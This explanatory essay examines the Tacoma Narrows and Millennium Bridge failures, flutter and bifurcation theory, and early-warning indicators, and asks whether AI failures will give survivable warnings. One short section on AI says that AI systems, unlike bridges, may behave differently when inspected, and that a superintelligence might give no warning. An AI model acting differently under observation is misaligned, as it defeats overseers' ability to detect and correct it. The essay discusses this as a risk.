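# Do threshold failures give survivable warnings? Tacoma Narrows, the Millennium Bridge and the correction of AI systems by trial and error

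## Two bridges and the question they raise

A threshold failure begins when a load or condition passes a critical value, below which little seems wrong. The best-known examples are two suspension bridges: the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, which collapsed in a moderate wind in 1940, and the Millennium Bridge in London, which swayed under its first crowds in 2000. The London bridge's sway was a recoverable failure, because engineers closed the bridge, worked out why it moved, repaired it and reopened it. The difference matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because some developers propose to make their systems safe by iterative correction, which means repeatedly using a system, observing its failures and fixing them. That method depends on survivable warnings, which are signs of danger that appear before irreversible harm and leave enough time to act.

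### The bridges

The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened on 1 July 1940. It was about a mile long and only 39 feet wide, and its deck rose and fell in the wind. *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, by Washington State's transport department (WSDOT), reports that workmen finishing the deck in May were already chewing lemons against seasickness. Drivers later saw the cars ahead sink almost out of sight and come up again, and the bridge became known as Galloping Gertie. On the morning of 7 November, in a wind of about 42 miles per hour, the deck stopped moving up and down and began to twist. About an hour later the centre span fell into Puget Sound. All the people on the bridge escaped, but a dog left in a car died.

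The Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames between St Paul's Cathedral and the Tate Modern gallery, opened on 10 June 2000. London Museum's *London’s Millennium Bridge* reports that about 90,000 people crossed it that day. Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, by two engineers from Arup, the firm that engineered the bridge, gives a figure of up to 100,000, with as many as 2,000 on the deck at once. When the crowd was dense, the deck moved sideways so much that many people had trouble walking and held on to the balustrades. The movement died down when the crowd thinned or stopped walking. The bridge closed on 12 June and reopened in February 2002 with devices that absorb the motion.

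### How a steady load makes a structure swing

A child's swing can move forwards and backwards, sway sideways or twist on its ropes. Each of these patterns is a mode, and each has its own frequency. Both bridge decks had many such modes. The centre span of the Millennium Bridge swayed sideways at 0.49 cycles per second, or roughly once every two seconds, and the south span at 0.77. Tacoma Narrows twisted more slowly. F. B. Farquharson, the engineering professor studying the bridge, timed one cycle every five seconds with a stopwatch. Olson, Wolf and Hook (2015), in *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse*, counted film frames and found that the video copies most people have seen show this motion 50 per cent too fast.

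A swing that nobody pushes comes to rest because air and friction take energy out of it. This loss is called damping. Engineers express it as a damping ratio, a percentage of the damping that would be just enough to stop the swing from oscillating. At a ratio of 1 per cent, the motion shrinks by about 6 per cent each cycle and takes eleven cycles to halve. Bridge Design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000) gave the bridge's measured damping as around 1 per cent. For the repair, Arup's engineers calculated that the slowest sideways mode needed more than 20 per cent, at which a sway loses over 70 per cent of its size in a single cycle.

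Now suppose a helper pushes the seat of the swing in whatever direction it is already moving, and pushes harder when it moves faster. If the helper puts in less energy than friction takes out, the swing still comes to rest, but more slowly. If the helper puts in more, the swing goes higher each time, which is called negative damping. The helper doesn't need a sense of rhythm, because the seat's movement sets the timing of the pushes.

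In resonance, by contrast, an outside force has its own rhythm, which happens to match the structure's natural frequency. Tacoma Narrows was not a case of resonance, though physics textbooks long said it was. The steady wind supplied the energy, but the deck's own motion set the timing. The deck twisted once every five seconds, and the wind was not gusting at that rate. The wind did shed whirls of air from the deck at a regular rate, but Green and Unruh, in *Tacoma Bridge Failure*, put that rate at about one per second in a 42 mile-per-hour wind, five times too fast to drive the twisting.

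MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, a note for a course on differential equations, reduces the matter to one line. If θ is the angle by which the deck tilts away from level, then approximately

θ″ + (b − a₁)θ′ + ω²θ = 0

where θ′ is the speed of the twisting, θ″ its acceleration, ω the natural frequency of the twisting mode (in radians per second), b the bridge's own damping, and a₁ a quantity that depends on the wind speed. The peaks of the motion change with time t as eᵏᵗ, where k = (a₁ − b)/2. In a light wind a₁ is negative, so the wind adds damping and steadies the deck. As the wind rises, a₁ passes zero and begins to cancel b. Once a₁ exceeds b, k turns positive and the slightest twist grows exponentially. For Tacoma Narrows the crossing point lay near 40 miles per hour. Wind-tunnel tests made soon after the collapse support this picture: as Green and Unruh report, the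 damping that the wind contributed changed sign at a critical speed, and above that speed it grew more negative roughly in proportion to the wind.

In London the walkers took the place of the wind. Arup's tests with crowds on the deck showed that the average sideways force from a walker was proportional to the sideways velocity of the bridge, which is just how the helper at the swing behaves. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, write the total damping as c₀ + Nσ, where c₀ is the bridge's own damping, N the number of walkers and σ the average contribution of each one. Over wide ranges of walking and bridge frequencies σ is negative. The total therefore reaches zero at a critical number of walkers,

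N = −c₀/σ

and beyond it the sway grows. Arup's engineers thought that people fell into step with the moving deck and so drove it. Belykh and colleagues argue that walkers who are out of step with one another are enough to start the motion, and that any falling into step comes afterwards. On either account there is a critical number.

The formula also explains why a threshold is hard to see from below. If a bridge with 1 per cent damping carries nine-tenths of the critical crowd, only 0.1 per cent damping is left. A small sway then takes 110 cycles to halve instead of eleven, but it still dies away, and the people crossing would probably notice nothing. With a fifth more people, the same small sway grows. Arup's engineers concluded that a bridge's good behaviour under lighter loads is no guide to its behaviour at the critical one. An engineer could have seen the margin shrinking by measuring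 how quickly vibrations died out, but not by checking only whether the bridge was moving.

### Five tests of a warning

Whether a sign of trouble amounts to a survivable warning depends on several conditions, and a failure can meet some of them and miss others. The rest of the discussion uses these five tests:

1. A sign appears before irreversible harm.
2. The sign belongs to the mechanism that will do the harm.
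3. Lead time exceeds response time. Lead time runs from the first recognisable sign to irreversible harm; response time is what people need to recognise the sign, decide, and stop or repair the system.
4. Someone with the authority to stop or repair the system acts.
5. The repair removes the cause.

Tacoma Narrows shows why the first two should be kept apart. The bounce was impossible to miss, but it was a vertical mode, which engineers had judged to be self-limiting, and a twisting mode destroyed the bridge. The MIT note leaves open whether the earlier oscillations were a warning sign. They were probably a weak one. They proved that wind could move the deck, which was reason enough to investigate, but their size did not show how close the deck was to twisting. About an hour and a half before the twisting began, a state engineer drove across and saw the familiar wave, smaller than on other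 days. In London, the motion that alarmed people was the same motion that would have done any damage, and it rose and fell with the crowd.

The fourth test is about people and institutions, so a structure can meet every physical condition and still fail it. The Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol passed because, after crowds walking home from a yearly balloon festival set it swaying, the trust that runs it commissioned an engineer to record the motion. The measurements showed two sideways modes moving at once, neither in tune with the average walking pace. The trust now closes the bridge at the festival's peak times. This removes the load only while somebody enforces the closure, and the bridge itself is as susceptible as before, so it is debatable whether the closure passes the fifth test. The steel cables that engineers used to tie down the side spans at Tacoma plainly failed that test,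 because they reduced the bounce in those spans but had no effect on the centre span, the part that fell.

### People, structure and profession

Calling a failure "survivable" also requires saying who or what survives it. This could be the people using the structure, the structure itself, or the profession that has to learn from the failure, and some may survive when others do not.

No people died at Tacoma Narrows, but the bridge was lost, partly because saving the people took less time than saving the bridge. Police could close the road within minutes, and the deck twisted for an hour, which was long enough for the people on it to crawl or run to the ends. The engineers planned to install steel shields to deflect the wind, but these needed ten days to have a useful effect and 45 days to cover the whole bridge. The hour of twisting therefore passes the third test for the people but not for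 the structure. WSDOT lists the towers and main cables as scrap, but the piers and cable anchorages were undamaged, and the replacement bridge of 1950 stands on the old piers.

People can also die when the bridge survives. Belykh and colleagues describe a bridge over the Bassac River in Cambodia that began to sway in 2010 with more than 7,000 people on it, on their way to a water festival. The crowd panicked, and 456 people died in the stampede. At Angers in France, in 1850, a bridge collapsed under a marching battalion, and 226 soldiers died.

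The bridge-building profession survived the Tacoma Narrows collapse of 1940 and learned from it. *Tacoma Narrows Bridges*, a historical note by the American Society of Civil Engineers, describes an immediate crisis in the design of suspension bridges. Engineers around the world re-examined existing spans, and an advisory board of leading American designers studied the effects of wind from 1942 to 1954. The replacement bridge, opened in 1950, has a deeper and wider truss and slots in its deck to let air through, and it has suffered no wind damage. The United States government now requires a wind-tunnel test of the preliminary design for every bridge built with federal money.

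But engineers can learn from a failure and later forget the lesson. Four months after the Tacoma Narrows collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor of civil engineering at Columbia University, published a review of more than a century of suspension bridge failures. Wind had shaken and wrecked light, flexible decks before. The last major case was in 1889, and Finch concluded that the designers of the 1930s had forgotten. There were also warnings before the Millennium Bridge swayed in London. Belykh and colleagues count at least 30 bridges that have swayed sideways under walkers, a good number of them before 2000. One was the Auckland Harbour Bridge, a large, conventional road bridge that was filmed swaying under a crowd of demonstrators in 1975. These cases were almost harmless warnings of the right mechanism, but Arup's engineers explained that they had not been widely published, so practising designers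 did not know of them.

### The claim about AI

Optimists claim that AI systems will fail in small, visible ways before they fail in large ones, so developers can correct each fault before a more capable system arrives. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* treats learning from the current system as the way to make the next one safe. The company reaffirmed this approach in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), after pausing access to a new model because of failures its tests had missed. People in the field use the term "warning shot" for a failure that is serious enough to show a danger but small enough to survive.

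The two bridges are a fair test of this claim in one respect. Both went into service with a fault their designers did not know about, both moved visibly before anyone was hurt, and capable engineers studied both, yet only one survived. Each of the five tests can also be applied to an AI failure. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives a similar list, in which a useful warning shot is timely, visceral, sudden and unexpected. Most of these criteria concern whether society will take notice, which the fourth test covers.

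The comparison is limited because a bridge has no aims and does not behave differently when an inspector is present. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would give no warning shot, and that people could easily draw the wrong lesson from the failures of weaker systems. Bridges also fall one at a time, so however badly Tacoma Narrows had ended, engineers would have been left to study the wreck. The critics worry most about AI failures that would leave nobody to investigate them.

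## Gradual and abrupt onset: what decides whether the first motion is small

In the equation for the twisting deck at Tacoma Narrows, the wind's contribution to the damping depends only on wind speed, so the twist can grow without limit. That is impossible in a real deck, where the wind's contribution also depends on how far the deck is already twisting. This dependence determines whether the first motion past the threshold is small or large.

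The earlier example of a helper pushing a swing shows both kinds of onset. If the helper's pushes don't keep up as the swing goes higher, the swing settles into a small, steady motion just past the threshold. If the helper instead pushes disproportionately harder as the swing goes higher, each increase in motion draws harder pushes, and the swing climbs until something else limits it, such as the ropes going slack. Mathematicians call a change in a system's possible steady states a bifurcation. The first case is a gradual onset, or supercritical bifurcation, and the second is an abrupt onset, or subcritical bifurcation.

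### How large the motion becomes

Let a be the amplitude of a vibration, meaning the size of its peaks in arbitrary units, and let μ be its growth rate while it is still tiny. The value of μ is negative below the threshold, zero at the threshold and positive above it. The simplest equation for a gradual onset is

da/dt = μa − a³

The first term makes the motion grow or decay. The cubic term damps it, negligibly when the motion is small and strongly when it is large. Above the threshold the two terms cancel at a = √μ, so the steady amplitude is 0.1 at μ = 0.01 and 0.2 at μ = 0.04. If the load rises slowly past the threshold, the amplitude grows gradually from zero. If the load then falls back, the amplitude follows the same curve down to zero at the threshold.

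For an abrupt onset the simplest equation is

da/dt = μa + a³ − a⁵

The cubic term now has a plus sign, so motion promotes its own growth, and a fifth-power term supplies the eventual limit. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives steady amplitudes of

a² = (1 ± √(1 + 4μ))/2

An undisturbed system stays at rest as the load rises slowly to μ = 0, then jumps to an amplitude of about 1. Reducing the load slightly doesn't stop the large motion, which persists down to μ = −1/4, where its amplitude is still 0.71. Below that value, the system returns to rest. This difference between the loads at which the motion starts and stops is called hysteresis.

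Between μ = −1/4 and μ = 0 the system can either stay at rest or keep up the large motion, and the minus sign in the formula gives the amplitude that separates the two. At μ = −0.04, a disturbance smaller than about 0.2 dies away, and a larger one grows until the amplitude reaches 0.98. A strong enough gust can therefore set off the large motion before the load reaches its critical value.

| μ | Gradual onset: steady amplitude | Abrupt onset: large steady amplitude | Abrupt onset: disturbance needed to reach it |
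|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | none | not possible |
| −0.20 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| −0.04 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| −0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 | any |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.10 | any |

Whether a structure survives depends on its strength as well as on the onset. Suppose it breaks at an amplitude of 0.5. With a gradual onset it lasts until μ = 0.25, and if the load rises slowly, people see every smaller amplitude first. With an abrupt onset it breaks in the first jump. A stronger structure that can withstand an amplitude of 1.2 survives the jump, which serves as a violent warning, and doesn't break until μ reaches about 0.63.

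### How long the growth takes

"Gradual" describes how the steady motion depends on the load. It does not mean slow. While the motion is tiny, both kinds of onset follow the exponential law of the twisting deck, which Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Investigation on the Nonlinear Coupled Flutter Motion*, write with the damping ratio ζ in the exponent. When ζ is negative,

amplitude ∝ exp(|ζ|ωt)

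where ω is 2π times the frequency and t is time. Tenfold growth therefore takes 2.3/(|ζ|ω).

For the centre span of the Millennium Bridge, at 0.49 cycles per second, ω is 3.08 radians per second. If the bridge's own damping is 1 per cent and the crowd is 50 per cent above the critical number, the net damping is −0.5 per cent and the sway grows tenfold every two and a half minutes. A sway of one millimetre would reach ten centimetres in five minutes if nothing limited it. With a crowd only 10 per cent above the critical number, the net damping is −0.1 per cent and each tenfold increase takes twelve and a half minutes. Lead time is therefore inversely proportional to the excess over the critical number. Five minutes may be enough time to stop more people from walking onto a bridge, but not to repair it.

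Much of this time also passes while the motion is too small to notice, and an abrupt onset makes that worse. At μ = 0.01, motion with a gradual onset stops growing at an amplitude of 0.1. The equation for abrupt onset takes 196 units of time to grow from 0.01 to 0.1, but only 36 more to reach 0.9. Exponential growth at the original rate would have taken 220 units to get from 0.1 to 0.9. Somebody who first notices the motion at 0.1 and estimates the time left from the growth rate so far will therefore expect about six times as much time as they have.

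### Safe, explosive and dangerous bifurcations

*Safe, explosive, and dangerous bifurcations in dissipative dynamical systems* (Thompson, Stewart and Ueda, 1994) sorts thresholds in a more general way, by what an observer would see while slowly turning a control. The classification concerns the system's attractor, the state or pattern of motion that the system returns to after a small disturbance.

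At a safe bifurcation the new attractor grows continuously out of the old one, as in the equation for gradual onset. At an explosive bifurcation the attractor suddenly widens but still includes the old range of motion. A machine that vibrated within a narrow band might now occasionally burst out of it and return, and turning the control back would end the bursts. At a dangerous bifurcation, which includes abrupt onset, the attractor disappears and the system moves to a distant state. Turning the control back a little usually does not reverse this. "Safe" means only that the change is continuous, and a structure can still break if the load keeps rising after a gradual onset.

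A system at rest has few typical ways to become unstable when a single control varies. *Early warnings of critical transitions through vector autoregression* (Hobden, Ritchie and Ashwin, 2026) lists two. In a fold, the stable resting state meets an unstable one and both vanish, which is always dangerous. Some kinds of buckling are folds. In a Hopf bifurcation, the resting state gives way to oscillation, which is dangerous only when the onset is abrupt. The vibrations of the two bridges are of the Hopf type, so the sign of the cubic term matters a great deal for them.

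That sign can differ between modes of the same structure. *RG-Based Local Hopf Reduction and Slow-Manifold Reconstruction for Nonlinear Aeroelastic Systems* (2026) analyses a wing with a movable control surface. The wing can become unstable in two modes, one dominated by the control surface and the other by bending. Each mode has its own cubic coefficient, and so its own tendency towards gradual or abrupt onset. A mild start in one mode is therefore poor evidence about how another will start. Simulations of a two-generator power network, cited by Gholami and Sun (2020) in *The Impact of Damping in Second-Order Dynamical Systems*, also produced both kinds of onset.

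### Soft and hard flutter

Flutter is a vibration that sustains itself because the structure's movement changes the wind forces on it. Bridge engineers distinguish soft flutter, which settles at a finite amplitude, from hard flutter, which keeps growing until something breaks.

The classical theory of flutter predicts only hard flutter, because it assumes small motions and leaves out the forces that appear when the motion is large. Designers still use it to find the threshold. *Framework for a simulation-based aerodynamic shape optimization of bridge decks* (2022) describes the usual calculation, which raises the wind speed step by step until one mode begins to grow and takes that speed as the flutter limit. Two decks with the same limit may still behave quite differently just beyond it.

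Soft flutter settles because the energy entering and leaving the deck balances. Zhang and colleagues (2017) explain in *Experimental Investigations on the Nonlinear Torsional Flutter of a Bridge Deck* that the small-motion part of the damping adds energy during each cycle, while the part that appears at large amplitude removes the same amount. The balance must also be stable. *Stability State Evaluation of Hysteresis Flutter of a Bridge Girder* (2025) proposes an index for this and argues that when the index is negative, a deck will not hold a steady flutter in practice, even if the calculated forces balance.

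Soft flutter differs from gradual onset because it describes where the motion ends up rather than how it starts. In the equation for abrupt onset, the motion also settles at a finite amplitude, so a deck can have soft flutter and still jump into it.

The old Tacoma Narrows deck seems to have been like this. Engineers at Tongji University in Shanghai tested a section of the deck on springs and a 1:110 model of the whole bridge, then built a computer model from the measured forces (*Experimental and Computational Analysis of Large-Amplitude Flutter in the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, 2025). In the computer model, the flutter was soft for winds up to 3 degrees above or below the deck's plane, and the steady twist increased with the wind speed. But at 13.2 metres per second (about 30 miles per hour), an initial twist of 2 degrees died out, while one of 3 degrees grew into a large steady motion. The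 spring-mounted section needed an initial twist of 4.6 degrees at the equivalent speed, and the engineers attribute the difference to three-dimensional effects in a long span. A deck that passed every test with small pushes could still have twisted violently after a larger one.

The Tongji engineers explain both patterns by plotting total damping against amplitude. If damping is negative for small motions and rises through zero as they grow, the motion settles at the amplitude where damping is zero. If damping is positive for small motions, falls below zero and then rises above it again, it crosses zero at two amplitudes. A disturbance must push the deck past the lower one for the motion to grow, and the motion then settles at the upper one. In some of their section tests, the deck had two steady amplitudes, and a moderate push took it from the smaller to the larger.

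Other experiments have traced the hysteresis directly. In *Flow-induced oscillations of pitching swept wings* (2023), researchers mounted wings elastically in a flow and slowly increased the flow's forces relative to the stiffness of the mounting. The wings jumped from rest to large oscillations, which continued even after the researchers lowered this ratio below the value at which they had begun. *A Study on Post-Flutter Characteristics* (2024) reports hysteresis below the flutter threshold in wind-tunnel tests for a long suspension bridge with a double-deck truss, so the effect is not limited to wings or to the 1940 deck.

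### Which decks flutter softly

Modern long bridges often have shallow, streamlined box decks, whereas Tacoma Narrows had a bluff (blunt) H-shaped section with solid sides. If flutter tended to set in gradually on bluff decks and abruptly on streamlined ones, modern bridges would have higher thresholds but give less warning.

Some evidence supports this idea. Zhang and colleagues describe soft flutter as typical of bluff decks, and of streamlined decks when the wind strikes them at a large angle. Bluff or deep decks also mostly twist, while streamlined decks tend to combine twisting with up-and-down movement. Gao and colleagues review tests on thin plates, about the most streamlined shape possible, in which the flutter began with a sudden jump and its size depended on the initial push.

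Their own experiment is a counterexample. They hung a 1:65 model of a modern flat box deck, 9.14 times as wide as it was deep, on springs in a wind tunnel. Its shape came from the original design for China's Xiangshan Harbor Bridge. The flutter was soft both in level wind and in wind at an angle of 3 degrees. Its amplitude rose smoothly from zero as the wind speed increased, and did not depend on the push the engineers gave the model or on whether they were raising or lowering the wind speed. The sensors could follow the twist only up to about 5.4 degrees, so the test doesn't show what the deck would do beyond that.

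Bluff shapes also vary in whether their flutter diverges. Gao and colleagues cite tests of H-shaped sections by Matsumoto and others, in which flutter diverged in sections more than 3.4 times as wide as they were deep but not in narrower ones. The Tacoma Narrows deck was nearly five times as wide as it was deep, yet the Tongji engineers found soft flutter in it, so rules based on proportions alone are evidently unreliable.

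Small details at the edge of a deck can matter as much as its overall shape. For *Effects of the Configuration of Trailing Edge on the Flutter* (2021), engineers at the Harbin Institute of Technology built a model deck ten times as wide as it was deep, with a sharp front edge. They fitted it with five rear edges, from a 30-degree point to a flat vertical face, and raised the wind speed in steps until the model diverged.

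| Angle of rear edge | Steady flutter first seen (m/s) | Hard flutter (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 7.0 | 12.43 |
| 45° | 8.75 | 9.71 |
| 60° | 12.25 | 12.86 |
| 90° | 14.0 | 14.09 |
| 180° (flat) | none | 15.31 |

The sharpest edge gave by far the widest range of steady flutter before divergence. The flat edge withstood the strongest wind and gave no steady flutter first. This reverses the simple rule about bluff and streamlined shapes, at least for the rear edge. The results also suggest a trade-off between having a warning and withstanding strong wind, since the sharpest edge began to move in less than half the wind that the flat edge could stand. The trade-off isn't fixed, though, because the 45-degree edge diverged in the weakest wind of the five and still had a warning range of only about 1 metre per second. Some of the steps in wind speed were almost that large, so steady flutter may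 have begun at a slightly lower wind speed than the table indicates.

The results also show that, in soft flutter, motion that is steady at one wind speed can diverge at a slightly higher one. With the 30-degree edge, the motion held steady at 12.25 metres per second and diverged at 12.43, a speed 1.5 per cent higher.

Whether people on a bridge get a warning can depend partly on the vertical angle of the wind, which a designer cannot control. Gao and colleagues describe a design for the Lingdingyang Bridge, in a typhoon-prone part of China, with a flat box deck 12.4 times as wide as it was deep. At a wind angle of 1 degree, its flutter was soft and began at 74 metres per second, below the 83.5 that the design had to withstand. At the other angles tested between −3 and 3 degrees, the flutter was divergent and began above 83.5.

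In these tests, streamlined modern decks tend to give less warning than bluff old ones, but there are too many exceptions to treat this as a rule. Engineers have to test each deck, at several wind angles and with pushes of several sizes. Most of the evidence comes from short, rigid sections on springs, and the Tacoma Narrows model shows that a full span can need a smaller push than a section to start large motion.

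Citing soft flutter, the Tongji engineers propose that design codes allow limited flutter in extreme winds, as long as the amplitude stays too small to damage any part of the bridge. Current standards forbid flutter outright. The proposal makes sense where the steady amplitude is well known, but their finding about the 2-degree and 3-degree twists is a reason for caution. An amplitude limit protects a bridge only if engineers have also looked for larger steady motions that a bigger push could cause.

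### Telling the kinds apart before the threshold

Vibrations die out slowly near a threshold, and an engineer can measure this on a bridge. The standard early-warning indicators in other fields rely on the same effect, which researchers call critical slowing down. Because the system takes longer to recover from small shocks, its random fluctuations grow larger and each reading is more similar to the previous one.

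Hobden and colleagues show that these indicators can fail in oscillating systems because the oscillation can obscure the expected rise in fluctuations. They instead record several variables at once and estimate how each influences the next reading of the others. From this they calculate the system's growth rates and frequencies, which can distinguish an approaching fold from an approaching oscillation. In systems with both fast and slow parts, the oscillating pattern may appear only very near the threshold, so the information can come late. Growth rates and frequencies also describe only small motions, so they can't be used to predict whether onset will be gradual or abrupt, which depends on the cubic term.

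In *Early warning of critical transitions*, Sanders, Kuehn and colleagues (2026) try to estimate that term from data. They fit the equation du/dt = μu + su³, where u is the distance from rest, to a noisy record of a system that is still stable. A negative s points to a gradual onset and a positive s to an abrupt one. To test the method, they simulated systems of both kinds at different distances from the threshold and with different record lengths, using 100 runs for each setting. They scored it by the probability that a randomly chosen abrupt run would get a higher s than a randomly chosen gradual one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

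The method works if the record is long enough. In units that measure μ relative to the strength of the noise and the cubic term, a record of length 5,000 gave almost perfect scores about 10 from the threshold. Records of 100 to 500 also approached perfect scores, but only near the point where random jumps become frequent. Records shorter than 10 mostly scored below 0.7. Near the threshold, a record of length 1 scored about 0.42, worse than chance, because the fit returned a strongly negative s for both kinds of system, which made an abrupt onset look gradual.

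Being closer to the threshold improves the score, as does stronger noise, because the cubic term shows itself only when the system wanders some way from rest. With an abrupt onset, however, the same wandering can carry the system over the border and set off the jump early. Sanders and colleagues give an approximate formula for the average wait before this happens,

T ≈ (π / (√2 |μ|)) exp(μ²/2)

As the distance from the threshold falls from 5 to 3.5, the expected wait drops by a factor of about 400. The system may therefore fail while an observer is waiting for a clearer reading. It is safer to collect a long record while the threshold is still far away.

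Measuring many points at once also helps. A second set of simulations modelled a system spread out in space, and the method needed much shorter records because each reading covered the whole system. But a jump could begin anywhere in the spread-out system, and it seemed more prone to early jumps.

The scores probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. Sanders and colleagues left out runs that had already jumped before the record ended, so the results apply to systems that lasted long enough to be diagnosed. The simulations also followed the same equations that the method fitted. An engineer with a real bridge would have to decide which terms to include, and would need fluctuations large enough to reveal the cubic term, even though the bridge is built to keep them small.

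## Tacoma Narrows: four months of one motion, one hour of another

Engineers watched the deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge move for six months and spent most of that time trying to stop it. This motion was vertical and never exceeded a few feet. Green and Unruh point out that the deck stayed level from side to side in every mode seen before 7 November 1940. That morning it began to twist, and the twisting destroyed it in about an hour.

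### Six months of remedies

The bridge was so flexible partly because the state wanted a cheaper one. Clark Eldridge, a state bridge engineer, had designed a deck stiffened by trusses 25 feet deep, at a cost of $11 million. Leon Moisseiff, one of the country's most eminent bridge designers, replaced the trusses with solid steel girders 8 feet deep. His version cost $6.4 million, according to an article in STRUCTURE magazine. Moisseiff relied on deflection theory, in which the dead weight of a long suspension bridge supplies much of its stiffness. David Steinman, a rival designer, later said that the calculations allowed for the weight of the bridge, its traffic, changes of temperature and the steady push of the wind, but not for the forces a steady wind can produce in time with the deck's own movement (summarised in ASCE, 2021).

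In the summer of 1939 the state's engineers heard rumours of small waves in the deck of the new Bronx-Whitestone Bridge in New York, which Moisseiff had also worked on. They saw waves in their own deck in the first week of May 1940, while workmen were still finishing it. Moisseiff told them that other new bridges were moving in a similar way, though much less.

That month the engineers fitted four hydraulic jacks at the towers as shock absorbers. The jacks made no noticeable difference, according to WSDOT's *"Galloping Gertie" collapses November 7, 1940*. The state's Toll Bridge Authority then hired Farquharson to find a remedy through wind-tunnel tests. He and his students built a 54-foot model of the whole bridge and an 8-foot model of a section of the deck.

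Farquharson also recorded the real deck's waves and the wind speed, and the two were poorly related. Observers once recorded waves with an amplitude of 48 inches in a wind of 3 to 4 miles per hour, while on other days the deck was motionless in winds of up to 35. STRUCTURE magazine reports that traffic had no effect on the motion.

In October workmen anchored the side spans with tie-down cables and ran diagonal wires between the main cables and the deck at mid-span. Farquharson and the state's engineers believed they had solved the problem. On 1 November the eastern tie-down cable broke in a high wind, and workmen immediately began to repair it. The deck stayed steady through several storms that autumn, with winds of more than 50 miles per hour.

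Meanwhile, the state's engineers told local newspapers that the bounce was normal and that they were installing devices to control it. The Toll Bridge Authority was pleased with its revenue and hoped to find cheaper insurance. Some of the people who had built the bridge were less confident. F. S. Heffernan, whose company had supplied the sand and gravel, offered to bet a design engineer that the bridge wouldn't last a year.

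Farquharson finished his study on 2 November, after defence research had delayed it. He concluded that the solid girders probably caused the movement. The state could cut holes in them to let the wind through or cover them with curved steel to deflect it. On 6 November Farquharson, Eldridge and a federal engineer agreed to install deflectors, beginning on the south side of the centre span. Eldridge began preparing sketches and getting prices for the steel on 7 November. On the engineers' schedule, the bridge would have had useful stability in a south wind by 17 November, a fully covered south side by 21 November and deflectors along the full length of both sides by 22 December.

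### The morning of 7 November

The wind that morning came from the south-west. Shortly before ten o'clock the deck was rising and falling about 38 times a minute, with a total travel of about 3 feet. Accounts differ on whether this motion was unusual. Eldridge had found the waves smaller than usual earlier that morning, but Vice's *the myth of galloping gertie* describes larger-than-usual waves in the last hour before the twisting.

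At 10:03 the motion suddenly changed. The frequency fell to about 14 cycles per minute, and later to 12. The middle of the span stayed almost level while the two halves of the deck tilted back and forth in opposite directions. The tilt was small at first, but by 10:07 it had reached as much as 45 degrees, which put one edge of the roadway 28 feet above the other.

The deck went through only about 50 twisting cycles in four minutes. If the twist began at one degree, it must have grown by an average of 8 per cent per cycle, which corresponds to a net damping ratio of about −1.2 per cent. The earlier remedies had taken weeks to install, and no engineer could have designed and fitted another in four minutes.

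Closing the bridge protected people, but it could not protect the deck from the wind. At one point the wind dropped and the span steadied, so the deck might have survived if the lull had lasted.

Farquharson had already seen his model twist this way in the wind tunnel under certain conditions. He later told reporters that he and his colleagues had said at the time that if the real bridge did the same, "it would be the end of the bridge". Yet while he filmed the real deck twisting, he still believed that it would settle down. At 10:55 he went out onto the centre span to try to rescue the dog from the abandoned car. The first long section, 600 feet of roadway, fell at 11:02. Almost all the rest fell about six minutes later, according to Olson and colleagues.

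### Why the bounce stopped growing and the twist did not

In 2022 fluid dynamicists simulated the wind and the whole bridge together in three dimensions. They started with a motionless deck in a wind of 18 metres per second (40 miles per hour) and gave it no initial push. The simulated deck first bounced and then twisted, at frequencies close to those recorded in 1940.

The bounce began with whirls of air coming alternately off the upper and lower edges of the blunt deck. In the simulation, they came off at nearly the natural frequency of one vertical mode, whose wavelength was a fifth of the span, and pushed the deck in time with its own movement. This is close to the resonance that textbooks wrongly blamed for the collapse. The bounce grew exponentially, then levelled off.

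The twist started much smaller and kept growing exponentially. As the deck tilted, a large whirl of air formed above or below its windward edge and moved across it, pushing the deck further in the direction it was already turning. The deck's motion now set the timing of the whirls, which formed less than a quarter as often as they do on a stationary deck.

To find out whether one motion had caused the other, the researchers repeated the simulation with parts of it switched off:

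| Change to the simulation | Bounce | Twist |
|---|---|---|
| None | Levelled off | Grew exponentially |
| Deck unable to move vertically | None | Still grew, slightly more slowly |
| Deck unable to twist | Levelled off at a lower level | None |
| Wind removed once the deck was bouncing | Stopped growing | Stopped growing |

The twisting depended on the wind but not on the vertical motion, so engineers could have eliminated the vertical motion and still lost the bridge.

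The researchers also lowered the wind speed to find the threshold. At 9 metres per second the twist still grew exponentially. At 8 it levelled off at less than one degree. The critical speed was therefore between 18 and 20 miles per hour, less than half the wind speed on the day of the collapse. It follows a simple rule:

critical wind speed ≈ 4 × twisting frequency × deck width

For a twisting frequency of 0.19 cycles per second and a width of 12 metres, this gives a critical speed of about 9 metres per second. A deck that is stiffer against twisting has a higher twisting frequency, and so a higher critical speed.

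The simulation has two main simplifications. It leaves out the bridge's own damping, so the motion grows too readily, and it treats air as far more viscous than it is to keep the calculation manageable. But earlier calculations and wind-tunnel tests give similar critical speeds, with a factor between 3.5 and 4.4 instead of 4, so the result does not depend on these simplifications alone.

The two mechanisms also help to explain why the bounce was a poor guide to the danger. A bounce driven by whirls is largest when their frequency matches that of a vertical mode, so a stronger wind can reduce it, whereas the tendency to twist increases with wind speed. But this doesn't account for the waves of 16 cycles per minute recorded in a wind of 4 miles per hour, when the whirls would have come only about five times a minute.

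Engineers can measure how quickly a small twist dies away even on a full-sized bridge. *Tacoma Narrows 50 years later*, by Irwin, Stoyanoff and colleagues, describes a test of this kind on the replacement bridge, done before the state built a second bridge beside it. The engineers hung a mass of about 1.3 tonnes from a forklift truck, swung it from side to side until the deck was twisting steadily, then stopped the mass and recorded how the motion decayed. They had first recorded the bridge for a week under ordinary wind and traffic, but found it hard to identify the twisting modes at all from those recordings. Even careful observation of the deck in 1940 was therefore unlikely to reveal how close it was to twisting.

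### Why the deck had not twisted before

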